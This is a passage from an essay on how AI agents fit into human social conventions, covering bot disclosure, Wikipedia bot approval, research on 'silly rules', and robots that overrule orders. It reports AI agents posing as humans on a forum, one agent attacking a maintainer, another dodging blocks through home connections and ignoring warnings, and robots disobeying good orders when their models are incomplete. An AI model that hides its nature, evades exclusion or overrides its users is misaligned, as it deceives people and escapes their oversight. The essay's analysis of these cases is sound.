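But the benefit depends on people not knowing how common hidden bots are. Suppose people cooperate 60% of the time with partners they take for human and 40% of the time with known bots, and 30 of every 100 partners are bots. If all the bots have labels, the average rate of cooperation is

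0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54%

If the labels are removed and people learn that 30% of their partners are bots, but not which ones, a proportional adjustment would have them cooperate with everybody 54% of the time. The average cooperation rate is the same as with labels, but bots receive cooperation 14 percentage points more often and humans 6 points less often. Hidden bots raise total cooperation only while people underestimate how many there are. Once people know the number, the bots benefit from trust that people would otherwise have given one another.

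The size of the bias also varies. In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues ran in Japan, people cooperated with an AI agent about as often as with a person, so hiding that the agent was an AI would have barely increased cooperation there.

The game also guarantees that cooperation benefits both sides, which an online forum does not. A member of r/changemyview who is persuaded by a made-up story may end up with a worse opinion than before. Even if the outcome is good, the person might have had reasons to avoid dealing with a machine, and concealment takes that choice away. The experiment does not justify breaking a forum's disclosure rule, but it is a reason to look for other ways to earn trust. On Wikipedia, for example, editors approved a clearly labelled bot, ClueBot NG, to remove vandalism, watched how it performed, and have relied on it for years.

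### Holding an agent to the rules

A community can enforce its norms on an AI agent only if people can recognize it as one, find someone who will take responsibility for it, and keep it out if necessary. The table compares the cases on these points.

| Agent | Did people know it was a machine? | Who answered for it? | Could they keep it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved Wikipedia bot | Yes | Its operator | Yes |
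| TomWikiAssist | Only after patrollers noticed | Nobody at first | Yes, by blocking its account |
| Matplotlib agent | Yes | Nobody at the time | From the code, but not from attacking a maintainer elsewhere |
| Accounts on r/changemyview | No | The researchers, afterwards | Not while they were secret |
| Perplexity's shopping agent | Disputed | Disputed | Not under the current ruling |

Identifying itself puts an agent at a disadvantage, since people resist wording that they think comes from AI. Operators therefore have a reason not to label their agents, and communities cannot count on detecting the unlabeled ones. Researchers had trouble telling which petrol stations used pricing software, and a careful agent that posts at a human pace is even harder to detect. Another suspected agent on Wikipedia, HermeneuticMind, hid behind home internet connections and ignored warnings until editors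 blocked it in March 2026.

A label that doesn't link the agent to an operator is not enough either, as the Matplotlib case shows. Opening a new account is usually free, so blocking an agent has little effect on its operator unless the operator has something else to lose. Wikipedia solves this by tying each bot to an established editor, whose own account is at risk if the bot misbehaves. This doesn't require the operator's legal name. Wikipedia strictly protects its editors' anonymity, and TomWikiAssist caused a further problem when it volunteered what it said was its operator's full name.

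The power to exclude agents can also do harm, for example if a platform uses it to keep out a competitor or a moderator uses it to avoid criticism. Wikipedia lets bot operators appeal a refusal on a public noticeboard, where other editors can disagree with the Bot Approvals Group. This protects useful bots without requiring editors to argue with a bot that is already causing trouble.

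## Who may decide that a human convention should change?

Wikipedia's editors can vote on which bots to admit and on the rules those bots must follow. Few other places where agents work have such a procedure. When an agent on a road or in a workplace encounters a convention that looks wasteful or harmful, its designers can make it conform or have it try to change what people do, but it isn't obvious that the designers should make this decision.

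### Why existing conventions deserve the benefit of the doubt

The simplest reason to keep a convention is that people use it to coordinate. In the game of A and B, a lone agent that played the better convention left everyone it met worse off.

A convention may also serve a purpose that an outsider can't see. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes groups in Latin America whose cooks add a handful of ash to maize as they prepare it. The cooks generally can't say why, except that it is their tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, a vitamin that prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. A kitchen robot that left out the ash would get no immediate sign of a mistake, because the disease takes time to develop.

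Even a convention with no such benefit may matter a great deal to the people who live by it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, give the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they used only nine of the 402 arrows they carried and shot most of their game with a shotgun. All but one of the men use only dark feathers, and the others mock him for using bright ones. An AI system could work out that dark feathers make no difference to an arrow's flight, but the Awá would not accept bright-feathered arrows from it.

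### What pointless rules can do for a group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to find out why groups might have "silly" rules, meaning rules where nobody else directly gains or loses when a person follows them. Many dress codes are silly in this sense, but speed limits are not.

In the model, the 100 members of a group meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member is the potential victim of an outsider who may break a rule, and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander would punish a violation. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Members can leave the group for good and get 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members would punish violations.

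Suppose 60% are punishers, but some upheaval has left members unsure. Each still guesses 60%, but with as little confidence as if they had met only two people. A single meeting with a non-punisher then lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and a member who looked no further ahead would leave, even though the group is worth staying in. If 90% of meetings involve silly rules, members see about ten bystanders for every important meeting, and nothing is at stake in nine of those ten sightings. After ten meetings with six punishers, the estimate is 7.2/12, or 60% again.

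In simulations of this situation, about three-quarters of the groups with 90% silly rules survived to the end, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were actually punishers, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better because staying made people worse off.

These benefits depend on the rules being only a small burden. Punishers in the model lose a little payoff at every meeting by signaling that they are punishers. If they lose 0.02 each time and 90% of the rules are silly, they lose 0.2 for each important meeting. They gain only 0.1 on average from an important meeting, because they are the victim half the time and gain 0.2 when they are. Groups like this collapsed quickly.

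Köster and colleagues tested a related idea with programs that learned by trial and error to collect berries. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. The programs could also punish one another. In some runs the poisonous berry was taboo. Any program that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and whichever program punished it gained a net 15 points.

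The programs learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the programs ate even less poison and were less likely to relapse into punishing players who had done nothing wrong. In their later account, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) explain that enforcing rules is a skill, and that the pointless rule gave the programs more practice. However, the extra taboo clearly raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Punishment reduced that total, since the group lost 20 points each time a player justly punished another.

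In both studies, researchers simulated groups and supplied their rules, so the results show how a pointless rule could help people but not whether any particular rule does. The argument is also a stronger reason to have some rules that are easy to follow than to keep the present ones. If a rule requiring dark feathers is useful only as practice in enforcement, a rule requiring bright feathers would work as well.

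Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of self-driving cars ignored people's silly rules. Thanking a driver who lets you in may be one of these rules. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, most of whom thought such gestures were important. If half the cars on a road never gave thanks, drivers would see less evidence that others still cared about good manners and might make less effort themselves, though nobody seems to have measured this.

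### When copying people does harm

Some habits don't deserve the benefit of the doubt. Tennant and colleagues cite studies that found drivers were less likely to yield to pedestrians from some racial groups. A car that learned when to yield by imitating those drivers could learn to do the same, and its designers might never notice because its driving would seem human.

Pedestrians have lived by road conventions for a century but had little say in them, so these conventions also don't simply belong to the people who follow them. In the 1920s, many pedestrians in American cities gave up the roadway to cars because they had no practical choice. Motoring groups then used the new habit as evidence that pedestrians did not belong in the street. In Britain, the architect of the first Highway Code (the official guide to road rules, published in 1931) was vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club.

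Machines can also strengthen norms that most people follow but privately dislike. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) cites research from the 1970s which found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation. A robot that learns from what people do in such a community will pick up the norm and become one more apparent supporter, which makes it harder for dissenters to find one another.

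A norm can also go out of date. Europeans largely stopped shaking hands within weeks of COVID-19's arrival, and a greeting robot trained the year before would have kept offering its hand. A robot that updates quickly has a different problem, because when someone breaks a norm, nobody can tell at the time whether that person is the first of many or just rude.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how personal assistants could slow change in this way. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile, experience pulls the user towards the values that would best suit current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by a distance of

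v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast its estimate catches up with the user, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. With the researchers' standard values (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the user lags by 0.08. Without an assistant the lag would be v/w, or 0.04, so the assistant doubles it. An assistant that learned five times as fast would add only 0.008 to the lag.

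This result is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it assumes that some set of values is best at any moment and that people move towards it on their own. Somebody who resisted a cruel regime would count as badly adapted in this model, though Tomašev and colleagues recognise that resistance can be a moral necessity. Still, the model shows that an assistant can hold people back just by faithfully reflecting what they used to think.

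The case for existing conventions is therefore weakest where a convention harms people who had no part in making it. But an agent can refuse to join in a harmful practice without trying to change anybody else. A car needs no one's permission to yield to all pedestrians equally, but getting other drivers to do so requires more confidence that the car's designers have understood the situation.

### When an agent thinks it knows better

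*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which a robot serves one person who knows what they want but sometimes gives poor orders. The orders follow the noisy-rational model described earlier. Here the probability of an order is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is its value to the person and a higher β means more mistakes. The robot estimates what the person values from these orders, then decides whether to obey.

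Suppose a passenger tells a car which of two routes to take. The motorway is worth 4 to her and the road through town is worth 2. If β is 2, she orders the better route 73% of the time, so a car that always obeys gets her about 3.5 on average. A car that has learned what she values takes the motorway every time and gets her 4. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person always gives the best order.

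Now suppose that the passenger also enjoys the view in town, which is worth another 3 to her, but the car's model leaves out views. The town route is then worth 5, and she orders it 62% of the time. Obeying her would yield about 4.6 on average. The car still calculates that the motorway is better, so it treats her good orders to go through town as mistakes and overrules them, which yields 4.

The same thing happened in the researchers' simulations. Robots disobeyed too often when their models left out things the person cared about, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually did as well as possible. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too much in the model rather than too little.

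The paper also offers a way to detect a bad model. For a trial period, such as the first ten orders, the robot obeys every order, even if it disagrees. For each one, it finds the preferences that would best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. With a good model, they nearly always would. If they often don't, the person is probably responding to something the model leaves out, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots with incomplete models and did not harm the others.

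A designer could treat conventions similarly, by having the agent follow the local habit for a while and record where it would have acted differently. If the agent can't explain why people do what they do, the most likely reason is a gap in its model, as with the robot that sees no use for ash. But the comparison is limited, because Milli and colleagues assume that the robot and the person want the same thing, which makes obedience a safe default. A convention can suit everyone who follows it and still hurt a bystander, and deferring to its followers won't reveal that harm.

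### One update, thousands of cars

Suppose each of 4,000 drivers has a 1% chance of adopting a dangerous new habit. About 40 of them will, and the others can see what happens to them. If a company with 4,000 cars has a 1% chance of putting the same habit into its software, the expected number of dangerous cars is still 40. But either none of the cars will be dangerous or all 4,000 will, and the change could happen overnight. A large enough fleet could also take a city past the tipping point for a new convention before anybody has discussed it.

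Tennant and colleagues argue that software also changes the kind of rules a road has. British drivers have laws they must obey, official advice they should follow and customs they usually keep, and they use judgement when these conflict. Software turns all of these into precise instructions, which tend to be stricter and more uniform from place to place than the customs they replace.

Some developers welcome the prospect. One computer scientist at a self-driving company told the researchers, "These systems educate people", and asked why the law shouldn't follow his company's rules if they were good. A supporter of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of rules for avoiding collisions, has suggested that the rules could become binding if regulators approved them. Tennant and colleagues add that if a human driver broke such rules before a crash, this might count as evidence against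 the driver. If the crash involved one of the company's own cars, the other driver would then be judged by a standard the company had written.

Large firms have always shaped how people behave in public. A haulage company that tells 4,000 drivers to hurry also affects everyone they pass. Those drivers can use their discretion, though, and some will refuse an instruction that seems dangerous. A company can withdraw a software update as quickly as it sent it out, which is an advantage over most other ways of changing behaviour. But the habits other people have formed in the meantime may last longer. In the experiment with automatic steering described earlier, drivers who had stopped taking turns did not clearly start again when the researchers switched it off.

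### Three ways to make the decision

A change that works like a policy should meet some of the standards people expect of policies. The people it burdens should have agreed to it, directly or through representatives, and should be able to find out what the agents do and why. The change should be reversible if it goes badly, and its benefits should not all go to the people who decided on it.

Waymo's assertive driving is a fair test of whether a company may change a convention through its own design. Passengers who dislike the style can choose another taxi, but a pedestrian at a crosswalk has no such choice. Waymo has given only general reasons for the style, though it could reverse the change with another update. The company, its passengers and the drivers behind its cars benefit most, while pedestrians bear much of the burden.

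**Public law.** Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or eases off the accelerator. Drivers can override it or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. This is a mild form of the option, mentioned earlier, of making human driving more like machine driving. It has a strong claim to legitimacy because legislators had already set the speed limits, and the system only prompts drivers to obey them. Speeding was already illegal, so the system doesn't take away a legal freedom, which answers people who object to it on those grounds.

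Tennant and colleagues cite an estimate, based on British trials, that a system which prevented nearly all speeding could halve fatal crashes. A system that drivers can switch off will presumably save fewer lives, but it is easier to accept. People have fiercely resisted enforcement they can't switch off. Speed cameras in Britain cut crashes causing death or serious injury by more than a third at camera sites, yet protesters in France vandalised more than half of that country's cameras in 2018 and 2019.

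Legislators could also write separate traffic laws for machines. *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025) simulates a road with one restricted lane and compares rules for which vehicles may use it. People traveled faster under rules that adapted to traffic and admitted some self-driving cars, favoring those carrying more people, than they did with an ordinary bus lane. The advantage was greatest when few vehicles were self-driving.

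Separate laws make sense where machines can do something that people can't, such as receive a new rule every few minutes. They would also let a legislature demand more of machines without asking people to change. But separate laws that lower the average delay can still be unfair. If 90 people each lose 10 seconds and 10 people each save 2 minutes, the average delay falls by 3 seconds, although most people are worse off. Drivers who can't afford a self-driving car would be delayed by a faster lane that they aren't allowed to use.

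Law can also serve whoever lobbies hardest, as the early Highway Code shows, and it is often slow. Britain required new cars to have seat belts from 1968 but did not make people in the front seats wear them until 1983. But legislators can correct a mistake. Britain abolished its speed limits in 1930 and brought back a limit of 30 miles an hour in towns four years later.

Coggins and Steinert recommend involving users and other affected people in the design of a robot, including those from marginalised groups. Researchers should ask them whether they support a norm or follow it only because they think others expect it. Asking in private would help, since people who wrongly believe that no one else doubts the norm are unlikely to speak up in a meeting.

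A majority can vote for a change that does more harm than good. Suppose that 60 drivers and 40 pedestrians use a street, and a new convention would save each driver 10 seconds but delay each pedestrian by 30. It would win by 60 votes to 40, although the pedestrians would lose twice as much time in total as the drivers gained. It is also hard to say who should vote. Wikipedia has a fairly clear body of editors, who can insist on disclosure and block a bot that ignores them, but the people who use a city street include visitors, children and people passing through.

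An agent might instead work out what everyone affected would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats many human rules as stored results of this kind of reasoning, which save people from having to bargain each time. An agent could then recognize that an "emergency vehicles only" sign no longer matters once the emergency is over. This reasoning works well for interpreting a rule whose purpose is clear, but it is a poor substitute for asking people whether they want a new rule, because the agent would be predicting their consent with the same model that may have left out what they care about.

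| Decision | Who agreed to it? | Can people see how it works? | Can they undo it? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's assertive driving | The company and its riders | Partly | Only the company can | The company, riders and drivers behind |
| EU speed assistance | Elected legislators | Yes | Drivers can switch it off, and legislators can repeal it | Most road users |
| Separate lane rules for machines | Legislators, if they adopt them | Less easily if the rules keep changing | Yes, unless the city rebuilds the road | Mainly people in the favoured vehicles |
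| Wikipedia's approval of a bot | Editors | Yes | Yes, by blocking the bot | Editors and readers |

No single decision-maker suits every case. A company can reasonably decide by itself how its agents should follow a convention that people already accept, and it can refuse to let them take part in a practice that harms others. It has a much weaker claim to decide when its plan requires people who never chose its product to change their habits. In a forum or a workplace, those people can usually decide for themselves. On a public road, the decision belongs to a legislature or a regulator, which should consult the people who stand to lose as well as the companies.

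The best objection is that waiting causes deaths, as it probably did in the 15 years before Britain made people wear their seat belts. A company with good evidence for a safer convention should not have to wait that long to try it. A regulator could allow a trial on a few streets, with public notice, published results and a fixed end date. The cars would then return to their old behaviour unless the regulator extended the trial, so the burden of proof would be on the company rather than on pedestrians.
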